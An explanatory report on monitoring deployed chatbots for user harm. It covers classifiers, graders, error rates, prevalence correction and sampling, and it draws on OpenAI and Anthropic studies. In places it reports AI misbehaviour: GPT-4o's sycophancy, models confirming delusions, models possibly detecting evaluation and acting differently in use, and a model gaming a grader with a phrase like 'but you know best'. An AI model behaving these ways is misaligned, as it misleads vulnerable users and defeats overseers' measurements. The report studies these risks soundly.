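# Monitoring deployed AI chatbots for signs of harm, and who should audit the monitoring

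## What post-deployment monitoring is and why testing before release is not enough

Post-deployment monitoring is the systematic observation of an AI system's use, outputs and effects after release. For a consumer chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the evidence comes mainly from stored conversations, along with users' ratings, complaints and reports from outside the company. Engineers have long monitored live software for faults, but monitoring a chatbot for harm to its users is newer, and it is needed because of what people now use chatbots for. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey of 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of those users, 66% found it beneficial and 11% said they had received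 harmful information about suicide. Only the companies could compare such answers with the conversations themselves.

Monitoring detects harm signals, which are observable patterns in conversations or reports that suggest harm may be occurring but do not prove it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a person who tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock because, after two nights without sleep, they have realised they are invincible. The message could be a sign of mania, a joke, or a line from a story. Even if the person is manic, the conversation does not show whether they then drove.

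### Blocking, enforcement and measurement

Three different activities go by the name of monitoring, and they often share software.

Blocking stops or changes a reply during the conversation. It relies on a classifier, a model that assigns a message or conversation to a category such as "possible suicidal intent". OpenAI blocks replies that its classifiers identify as going against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. Anthropic's version, which it calls "response steering", can add instructions to Claude's system prompt (background text that shapes how the model behaves) or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from answering at all.

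Enforcement concerns one user's account. OpenAI describes its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained staff then assess it in context. The company may ban the user, notify a teenager's parents or, if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, notify the police.

Measurement, or aggregate monitoring, produces a count, rate or summary across many users without making a decision about any one of them. For example, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

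Blocking, enforcement and population estimates have different requirements. Blocking needs a verdict within seconds, based on the conversation so far, and enforcement needs to be right about a particular person. A population estimate can still be accurate when many individual judgments are wrong, as long as someone knows how frequent the mistakes are. It can also use a random sample, which leaves most conversations unexamined. Figures from one activity can't replace figures from another. The number of blocked replies or closed accounts falls when users come to less harm, but also when the company looks less hard for it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, warn that a duty to report such numbers may give companies a reason to under-detect harm.

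### What tests before release miss

Before releasing a new model, a developer typically scores its answers to fixed sets of questions, has experienced staff talk to it, and gives it to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the existing version. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, went through these checks, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, a pattern known as sycophancy.

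According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the scored tests generally looked good and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead, completing the roll-out on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

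The A/B test involved real users, but it missed the problem because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and people can prefer a model that agrees with them. Monitoring real use helps only if it measures the right things. This problem was also easy to monitor because it showed in single replies and reached a very large number of people at once. Harms that develop more slowly or affect fewer people are harder to catch.

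Long conversations are one difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

Peart and colleagues tested a related weakness, whether chatbots miss warning signs that are scattered through a conversation. They and three community mental health support workers wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each scenario placed five cues, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well", in the same 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks. One version had all five cues in the last message, and the other had one cue every fifth turn. Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable reply for each case, and they hardly lowered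 this standard when the cues were scattered. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met it in 26–59% of conversations when the cues came together and in 3–6% when they were scattered. Claude Opus 5 fell from 97% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%.

The researchers tested bare models, with no system prompt and with reasoning switched off. The finished apps add classifiers and memory, which may change the outcome. Another Claude model graded the replies, and its grades agreed closely with one researcher's blind scoring of 80 of them. OpenAI had already announced a remedy in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI reported that these notes, together with new training, improved safe responses by 50% in long test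 conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave no starting rate, so readers cannot tell how many replies still fell short.

Better tests are part of the answer, and the Oxford method would work well before release. But its script had 21 turns, all written for one invented user, while real conversations can run to thousands of turns over weeks.

A chatbot's test results also depend on who the user is. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a model play users who each had one of five psychological vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, and one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky. Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, a judging model rated the chatbots' behaviour as more concerning with these users than with a simulated healthy adult who had the same aims, and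 the ratings worsened as the conversations went on. Risk was highest where normally supportive behaviour, such as validation, reinforced the thinking that made the user vulnerable. Newer models generally did better, with Grok the exception. The researchers instructed the simulated users to provoke failures, so we can infer little from the scores about how often real users encounter them.

Small changes in a user's behaviour can also make a chatbot fail more often. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study by Vals AI and Stanford University, simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the chatbots ran without a prompt written for teenagers, most of them had failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse that were 10–12 percentage points higher if the teenager pushed back on an answer. Developers can include pushback in tests before release, but those tests don't measure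 how often their own users push back.

After release, people's use of a chatbot changes in ways the tests did not assume. In its post on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. The model also changes after release, and GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year.

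Some effects take weeks to appear. Peart and colleagues cite a four-week study of 981 people in which those who used an assistant more each day reported greater loneliness and less socialising. Because the study compared heavier with lighter users, loneliness may have led people to use the assistant more. Their review also includes stronger evidence from a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults. The researchers gave some participants a deliberately sycophantic assistant, and those participants became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Such effects could occur without any single reply breaking a rule, and a developer that updates its model every few months would struggle to run a trial that long on each version.

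Monitoring has the opposite weakness. It picks up a problem only after people have met it, so it cannot replace the tests.

### Who holds the information

Stein and colleagues sort information about a released system into three kinds. The questions in the table come from *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), which has a plainer version of the scheme.

| Kind of information | Question | Examples | Who usually holds it |
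|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and use | Who uses AI? | Number of users; volume of requests by sector or region | Model hosts, meaning the developers or cloud firms that run the model |
| Application use | How is AI used? | Chat logs, user feedback, field tests | Providers of the application |
| Incidents and impacts | Which harms does AI cause? | Incident reports, surveys of affected people | Users, affected people and those who survey them; no single body |

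With ChatGPT, OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider, so one company holds the information in the first two rows. With other products, different companies can fill these roles. Duolingo built a language-learning product on GPT-4 and receives its users' data. The host also processes that data, but under an expectation of confidentiality. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, which makes usage data very hard to collect.

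The proposal's main claim is that these kinds of information are most useful when someone links them to each other and to a remedy. Stein and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which links data on a drug's effects across the population with individual doctors' observations and can then change the warning label or withdraw the drug. This link is missing for chatbots. A company can see that a user described a suicide plan but not what the user did next, while a family or hospital may know the outcome but never see the conversation.

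That link would join a person's medical history to their private conversations, and the proposal leaves open how to do this acceptably. Its suggestions include data donation, in which users give researchers their own chat histories, but volunteers may differ from other users. Stein and Dunlop add that government scanning of consumers' chats would limit political freedom. They also report uneven results in other industries, where accident investigation sharply reduced transport deaths only in high-income countries and incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow.

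### The state of practice

The fullest survey of how organisations monitor AI comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 it held three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published as NIST AI 800-4, conclude that people across the field agree on the need for monitoring, while best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still at an early stage. They add a reason for monitoring that the experiments above leave out: some models can detect that they are under evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. (Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for this and found no instance in their conversations.)

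The NIST authors divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operational: whether the service runs consistently;
- human factors: the quality and transparency of people's interactions with it;
- security: exposure to attack and misuse;
- compliance: adherence to laws, standards and policies;
- large-scale impacts: wide downstream effects, including whether the system promotes human flourishing.

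Harm to chatbot users falls under both human factors and large-scale impacts, two categories with wide gaps. Under human factors, Rao and colleagues list too little research on how people and systems influence each other over time, limited understanding of what users intend, and poor knowledge of who the users are, including children. Workshop participants raised this category more often, relative to the others, than the literature did, which Rao and colleagues think may be a sign of neglect. Under large-scale impacts, they note that collections of separate incidents can miss a harm spread thinly across thousands of people.

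Other obstacles apply across the categories. There are no trusted standards for methods or tools, companies have little incentive to share what they find, and monitoring may itself infringe privacy. Participants also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it, and the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are plentiful. One asked how anyone can trust a company's internal compliance monitoring. Another asked how monitoring differs from an audit. A third-party audit usually means that a body independent of the developer and its suppliers examines something against stated criteria and reports its finding. Monitoring is continuing observation, which such a body might examine.

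NIST AI 800-4 records what practitioners said and wrote. It did not involve inspecting any company's system, and its literature search stopped in June 2025, before OpenAI published its rates.

### Four numbers for judging a monitor

Another barrier on the NIST list is the shortage of "ground truth", meaning cases whose correct label is known. Without such cases, nobody can measure how well a classifier works.

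Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 conversations in a week, and 100 of them meet the written definition of possible suicidal intent. Prevalence, the share of conversations that meet the definition, is 0.1%. A classifier flags 90 of those 100, so its recall, or sensitivity, is 90%. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900 conversations. Its specificity, the share of those 99,900 that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 99%. Of the 1,089 conversations it flags in total, 90 meet the definition, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 8%.

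A company that published the share of flagged conversations would report about 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. When harmful conversations are rare, even a small error rate on ordinary ones can produce more false flags than correct ones. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the false flags to about 100 and raise precision to 47%.

The example assumed that the true cases were known. In practice, finding the ten missed cases means searching nearly 99,000 unflagged conversations, almost all from people who showed no sign of suicidal intent. Someone must also have written the harm taxonomy, which defines which conversations count and which replies are acceptable, and experts disagree about such things. When 27 clinicians rated chatbot replies for Weilnhammer and colleagues, two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. Can anyone measure the harm without intruding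 unduly on the conversations of the people monitoring is meant to protect? And who can vouch for the measurement when the company under scrutiny wrote the definitions and holds the data?

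## How harm signals are detected in conversations

A targeted detection system looks for a risk that someone has already described. Its designers write a definition of the risk, a model uses it to label stored conversations, people check some of the results, and software adds up the labels. Two studies have published the instructions given to the model, so readers can follow most of these steps. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, searched for emotional cues such as loneliness or affection. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), led from Anthropic, searched conversations with Claude for "disempowerment", meaning that the chatbot may be distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

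### Writing the definition

The first step is to define a harm taxonomy. Sharma and colleagues had a language model summarise conversations that users had rated, with attention to the balance of power between user and chatbot. They grouped similar summaries and chose categories based on these groups and their own reasoning. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 interview a researcher, generating examples one at a time and asking how severe each was, until the boundaries between severity levels seemed clear.

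The finished definitions contain some fine distinctions. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay scores "none" for distorted actions if the essay is for a science class, but "mild" if it is for an ethics class, because the topic involves moral judgment.

Take an invented exchange. A woman tells a chatbot that she can't face her sister's wedding and asks it to write the message saying so. She adds, "You always know what to say. I'd be lost without you." The chatbot writes the message, and she answers, "Perfect, sending it now." Four of the published definitions would probably give these labels:

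| Category | What it covers | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing human qualities (Phang and colleagues) | The user treats the chatbot as having human-like qualities | Yes |
| Distress from unavailability (Phang and colleagues) | The user shows dependency, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable | No |
| Reliance and dependency (Sharma and colleagues) | The user needs the chatbot in order to function | None or mild |
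| Action distortion potential (Sharma and colleagues) | The user hands over value-laden decisions or personal messages | Moderate |

Even the last label is debatable. The instructions list a request for help with declining an invitation as "mild" because little is at stake, but a grader might think a sister's wedding matters more than that. Two companies could also apply their own definitions correctly and get different counts. A company that tracked delegated personal messages would count a case here, but one that tracked distress at losing the chatbot would not.

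### Graders, thresholds and human checks

Both studies used a language-model grader, a general-purpose model that receives a category's definition and the conversation in a prompt and returns a label. A conventional classifier instead learns the category from many labelled examples. The ChatGPT study's standard prompt tagged the message to judge, included earlier messages as context, and allowed three answers: yes, no and unsure.

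Running a large model over every conversation is expensive, so both systems worked in stages. For ChatGPT, five broad classifiers first checked the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If a relevant one was positive, the system ran narrower classifiers, 20 in all, for things such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. For Claude, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

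The system also needs a threshold, the point at which a signal counts. Many classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, and lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. If the ratings are words, such as "moderate" and "severe", the designers choose which levels to report. In the Claude study, the grader rated 0.076% of conversations severe for distorted beliefs. Including moderate ratings raises the count to at least 7,200 of about 1.5 million conversations, or 0.48%, about six times as many.

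The human check compares the grader's labels with people's labels for the same conversations. This is awkward when the model is meant to keep staff from reading private chats. Phang and colleagues tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples and did not publish precision or recall figures. Sharma and colleagues drew their test cases from conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which may differ from ordinary conversations.

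### From messages to conversations to users

A system that grades single messages needs a rule for combining those grades into one for the whole conversation. The simplest rule is to flag any conversation that contains a flagged message, but this wrongly flags long conversations more often than short ones. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent. The rule would then wrongly flag about 10% of harmless ten-message conversations (1 − 0.99^10) and 63% of hundred-message ones (1 − 0.99^100).

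Phang and colleagues worked out a correction. If a conversation contains N graded messages and m of them are flagged, its score becomes the chance that a random draw of K messages would include at least one flag:

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and K is the length of a standard conversation. If K is 10, a conversation with one flag in 100 messages scores 0.1 instead of 1. A conversation with fewer than K messages still scores 1 if it has any flag. When the researchers applied the correction to data from their companion trial, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to other users' scores, but the overall pattern was similar. The correction suits cues that recur, such as affectionate language, but would be a poor choice for suicidal intent, where a single explicit message may be the only evidence.

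In the main ChatGPT analysis, the researchers gave the model each whole conversation in one query, which avoids adding up message-level errors. They then calculated the share of each user's conversations that triggered a classifier, so someone with one flagged conversation in 20 would score 5%. Counting users with at least one flagged conversation would give that person the same weight as someone whose conversations were all flagged.

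### The OpenAI and MIT study of ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues ran roughly 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading the conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation that was new when the study began in late 2024. They compared a random sample of the feature's users with "power users", who had each been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

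Power users triggered the classifiers more often, in some cases more than twice as often. The researchers then examined about 6,000 power users who held over 80% of their conversations in English. On most classifiers, most of these users triggered a flag in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. Signals appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of the conversations of a few people.

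An average over the whole platform would hide those few. However, everyone in this analysis was a heavy user of one feature, so the concentration may be different among ordinary users. The researchers also ranked people separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for loneliness may not be the same people as the top tenth for affection.

Among about 400 users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers measured something real. But a person can consider a chatbot a friend without coming to harm, and the survey was voluntary.

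The study also found that, among power users with at least 14 days of use, most trends over time were flat or downward, while a minority of users showed more emotional cues. Some later decline was likely in any case because people entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use. The researchers could not tell whether the increases came from the chatbot or from events in users' lives.

These findings describe ChatGPT at the end of 2024, and OpenAI has since turned to more clinical categories. In October 2025, it said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how the model recognises distress. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported the weekly rates OpenAI published at the same time for psychosis or mania, suicidal intent, and emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Emotional attachment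 is the category closest to the earlier study.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude held between 12 and 19 December 2025. The screening model passed 110,233 of them, or 7.35%, to the grader.

The grader looked for three kinds of distortion. It rated reality distortion as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion. It rated value judgment distortion as severe if the user systematically handed moral judgments to Claude, and action distortion as severe if the user handed over decisions across many areas of life. The researchers call these distortions "potential" because a conversation seldom reveals what a person truly values or did next. The grader also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.

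Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind varied widely by subject, from about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for healthcare and wellness to below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. The overall rate would therefore fall if coding made up more of Claude's use, even if personal conversations were no safer.

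The researchers also searched for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. They describe these figures as likely lower bounds, since people may never notice the problem or return to mention it. But they could check the grader against only a handful of confirmed cases. The figure for actions amounts to about 270 conversations, out of at least 13,172 with moderate or severe action distortion potential. If the grader wrongly flagged only 2% of those, its mistakes could account for the whole figure.

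The main severity scale had a better test. One person labelled 50 English conversations on all seven categories, giving 350 labels. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the label exactly in 74.29% of cases and came within one level in 96.29%. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would do so for every label except "severe". The test set also contained extra severe cases, which is reasonable when such cases are rare. But agreement on that mixture does not measure the grader's precision in ordinary use, where nearly every conversation is harmless.

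The screening model was tested separately on 5,000 conversations with user feedback. It discarded about 12% of those that the full grader rated moderate or severe in any category. Both are Claude models, so this test cannot reveal cases that both missed. Sharma and colleagues say their method offers a broad picture and should not be read as giving high-precision estimates.

Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for a limited period, so the analysis of trends over time used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but remained below 10%. It also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a change in what people discussed cannot fully explain the increase. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharp rise, although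 the increase took place over several months.

The people leaving feedback may also have changed. As models improve, fewer users complain about basic failures, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The study cannot separate these explanations, so the rise is weak evidence that Claude itself became more harmful.

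Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that a user's actions or value judgments had gone against their own values. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so users may have liked something else about it. Still, a company that relied on complaints and low ratings would miss people who were satisfied with a misleading answer.

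### Where detection fails

Systems that work in stages can miss indirect signals because a screening model could discard a conversation before the grader receives it. This could happen to conversations like those in the Oxford experiment, where warning signs were scattered among everyday tasks. The prompt in the ChatGPT study also allowed a "no" for extremely short messages that gave too little information. That is reasonable for "ok thanks" but risks missing signs that appear only when several short remarks are read together.

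Fiction can cause a classifier to miss real harm or to flag harm that isn't there. Phang and colleagues instructed their model to ignore the content of users' stories, so that a novelist's suicidal character would not count as a user in crisis. The same rule would miss someone who described their own plans through a character. In the Claude study, the category for treating the chatbot as an authority included conversations in which users demanded that Claude call them "Master", the reverse of what the researchers wanted. This was the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations they examined for that category. One group of conversations rated severe in the same category mixed creative role play with requests for guidance about life and relationships.

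Graders can also respond to superficial wording. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether replies supported disempowerment and found cases where the grader treated identical advice differently because one reply included a phrase such as "but you know best". If a developer trained its model against such a grader, the model might learn to add the phrase and keep giving the same advice, which would lower the measured rate with little change for users.

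Neither study offers evidence that its labels are accurate in languages other than English. Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, which removed a large part of their power-user group. Sharma and colleagues describe no such filter for their main sample, but all 50 conversations in their human check were in English. Their published rates may therefore include many labels on non-English conversations, where no one has tested the labels' accuracy.

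Signals spread over many sessions are harder still to detect. Because of privacy restrictions, Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation alone, so they cannot say whether the severe cases came from a thousand people or from a much smaller group who returned every day. Phang and colleagues linked conversations to users but stored only the classifier labels. Those labels show whether someone triggers a classifier more often over time, but they do not help when no single conversation contains enough to trigger one.

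A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could connect such signals. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's safety systems lead, told Platformer that memory might help ChatGPT understand how and why a person is struggling. But THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) described memory as making it harder to keep safeguards consistent.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health (*An update on our mental health-related work*), but the announcement included no results. When it introduced its safety summaries in May, OpenAI reported that with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm.

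In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect how the model reads later conversations. These are the company's own figures, and they measure the chatbot's replies, not how many people at risk the system missed.

Even with better memory, people could still disagree about the correct label. Clinicians on OpenAI's panel disagreed up to 29% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, according to Platformer, and agreement between clinicians was also low in the study of simulated vulnerable users. Sharma and colleagues could not measure such disagreement because only one person labelled the Claude conversations. A second labeller might have drawn the line between "moderate" and "severe" elsewhere, which would have changed the grader's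 74% agreement rate.

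## From flagged conversations to a rate of harm

OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, in early October 2025. On 27 October, it published estimates of how many users showed signs of three kinds of distress and how much better the updated model responded to them.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users active in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
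| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines, in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies that met the guidelines in a hard automated test, before and after the update | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

The two figures for suicide measure different things. The share of users covers "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so we can't use them to work out how many such messages a typical person at risk sends. The three user rates can't be added, because some people show more than one kind of distress. The share of users with at least one kind is between 0.15% and 0.37%.

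A share of users is also easy to confuse with a share of conversations. heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the disclosure, gives the 0.15% of weekly users as a share of weekly conversations. One such conversation may be enough to count a user, so the share of conversations could be much lower.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer multiplied this by OpenAI's rates and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with suicidal plans or intent, and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment. These totals are only as reliable as the rates, which OpenAI called an initial analysis that might change materially. OpenAI did not publish how many users it had examined, a margin of error, or the precision and recall of its classifiers, and it did not say whether it had corrected the rates for wrongly flagged conversations.

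### How many flags are correct

Suppose a chatbot has one million weekly users and 1,500 of them, or 0.15%, meet the definition of suicidal planning or intent. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% flags 1,200 of them. Its specificity is 99.9%, so it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 998,500 users, or about 1,000 people. Of roughly 2,200 flags, 1,200 are correct, a precision of about 55%.

In general, if π is the true prevalence:

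precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The classifier in this example flags 0.22% of users, nearly one and a half times the true rate. It would do worse with a rarer condition. If the true rate were 0.07%, it would flag about 0.16% of users, and only 36% of the flags would be correct. The rarer condition would be less than half as common as the first, but the unadjusted figures would make it look almost three-quarters as common.

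OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to count harm to pregnancies in police crash reports, warns that at a prevalence near one in a thousand, even a corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is near perfect.

A specificity of 99.9% for users is also harder to reach than it sounds, because false flags add up across a user's conversations as they do across messages. Suppose a user has 20 conversations in a week and is counted if any one of them is flagged. The specificity for each conversation would then need to be about 99.995%, if false flags are independent.

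Some wrong flags may still reflect real distress. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest (2026) found in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that their system's false positives were rarely harmless and were usually borderline under the policy. A system that monitors chatbot conversations might similarly flag people in despair who never mentioned a plan, but it could also wrongly flag novelists and worried relatives. A published rate for "planning or intent" should exclude all of these people.

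### Correcting the rate

If the company knows how often its classifier makes mistakes, it can estimate the true rate. The share of users flagged, or apparent rate, is made up of correct flags and wrong ones:

apparent rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model graders:

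estimated true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose OpenAI's 0.15% is an apparent rate and the sensitivity is 80%. The estimate then depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate | People among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19% | 1.5 million |
| 99.95% | 0.125% | 1 million |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 500,000 |
| 99.85% | 0% | none |

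At a specificity of 99.85%, false positives alone would account for the whole published figure. At any lower specificity, the estimated prevalence would be negative, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out is meaningless. A negative estimate would mean that the specificity figure was wrong or the sample was unusual.

Readers don't have enough information to tell which row of the table applies to OpenAI's estimate, and the table doesn't imply that the estimate is too high. OpenAI may already have corrected it, and the true rate would be higher than 0.15% if the classifier made almost no false flags but missed many people.

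Errors in sensitivity usually matter less. At a specificity of 99.95%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate from 0.125% to 0.17%. The exception is a classifier that misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of known kinds of fault and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. No formula can turn that zero into an estimate, and the paper concludes that only independent human labels could show the true rate.

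Measuring specificity accurately enough is the hard part. If reviewers check 3,000 harmless users and find that the classifier flagged none of them, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence. With an apparent rate of 0.15%, the true rate of harm could then be from 0.06% to 0.19%.

High agreement between a grader and people may not show that the grader can detect rare harms. Anthropic studied 4.46 million randomly sampled Claude conversations from April 2025 to learn how people use the chatbot for emotional needs. In pilot tests on a public dataset, Anthropic refined its definitions until people's labels and Claude's agreed more than 80% of the time. That may be good enough for common kinds of conversation, but if only 0.15% of users meet a definition, a classifier that never flags anyone will be right about 99.85% of users.

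Checking the flags themselves takes less work. The true rate equals the apparent rate multiplied by precision and divided by sensitivity, which in the first example is 0.22% × 55% / 80%, or 0.15%. Relabelling 400 randomly chosen flags would give the precision to within about five percentage points, and an outside auditor could repeat the exercise. Someone would still have to estimate sensitivity by looking for missed cases among users the classifier did not flag.

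At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues ordinarily report the uncorrected rate, but they apply the correction formula once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. Under this rule, a company with a measured rate of 0.15% could skip the correction only if its specificity were above 99.985%.

### How many users to examine

Even if every label is correct, a random sample can include too many or too few people at risk by chance. To estimate a prevalence π to within a fraction r of its value, with 95% confidence, a simple random sample needs about this many users:

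n = 1.96² × (1 − π) / (π × r²)

Estimating a prevalence of 0.15% to within a tenth of its value, or between 0.135% and 0.165%, requires a sample of about 256,000 users. For a condition that affects 15% of users, about 2,200 would be enough. The difference arises because accuracy depends mostly on how many true cases the sample contains, and 256,000 users would include only about 384. Even with samples that large, a change of less than about 14% between two weeks could be due to chance.

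A company can run a cheap classifier on far more people than this, or on everyone. That reduces or removes the sampling error but leaves the labelling error. With the classifier from the first example, larger samples would bring the estimate closer to 0.22%, when the true rate is 0.15%. Sample size matters most when each label needs a clinician or an expensive model.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of those labels. The company divides users into groups, or strata, with a classifier that takes little compute, then examines a larger share of the group where it expects more cases. It averages the groups' rates, weighting each by the group's share of all users, so examining more high-risk users doesn't inflate the overall rate.

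Suppose the classifier gives 1% of users a high score, and 12% of those users truly meet the definition. Among the other 99%, only 0.03% do. The overall rate is again about 0.15%. If reviewers divided their sample between the two groups in the best way, they would need to examine about 71,000 users instead of 256,000 for the same accuracy. Only around 11,000 would come from the high-scoring group. The rest would come from the low-scoring group, which is so large that a few cases the classifier missed there represent many people.

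Pinterest uses a finer version, in which each item's chance of selection rises with its risk score and the number of times people viewed it. Items more likely to be chosen then count for less in the estimate. Over a year of daily use, Dobi and colleagues found that the risk scores raised the share of violating items in their samples 6- to 11-fold. They label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas, typically enough to detect a change of about 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average.

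The estimate can become less precise if the company gives its risk scores too much weight. In Pinterest's simulation, using the scores with a moderate weight narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but quadrupling that weight made the margin nearly three times as wide as it was at the moderate weight. Low-scoring items then had such a small chance of selection that a single violation among them could shift the estimate substantially. A chatbot company would face this problem with people who hide their distress well, since a classifier would tend to give them low scores.

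Pinterest measures views of public content, and Dobi and colleagues withhold its absolute rates as confidential. Staff can look at the sampled posts, whereas checking the labels on chatbot conversations may require someone to read a private conversation.

### Why a weekly rate is not a yearly rate

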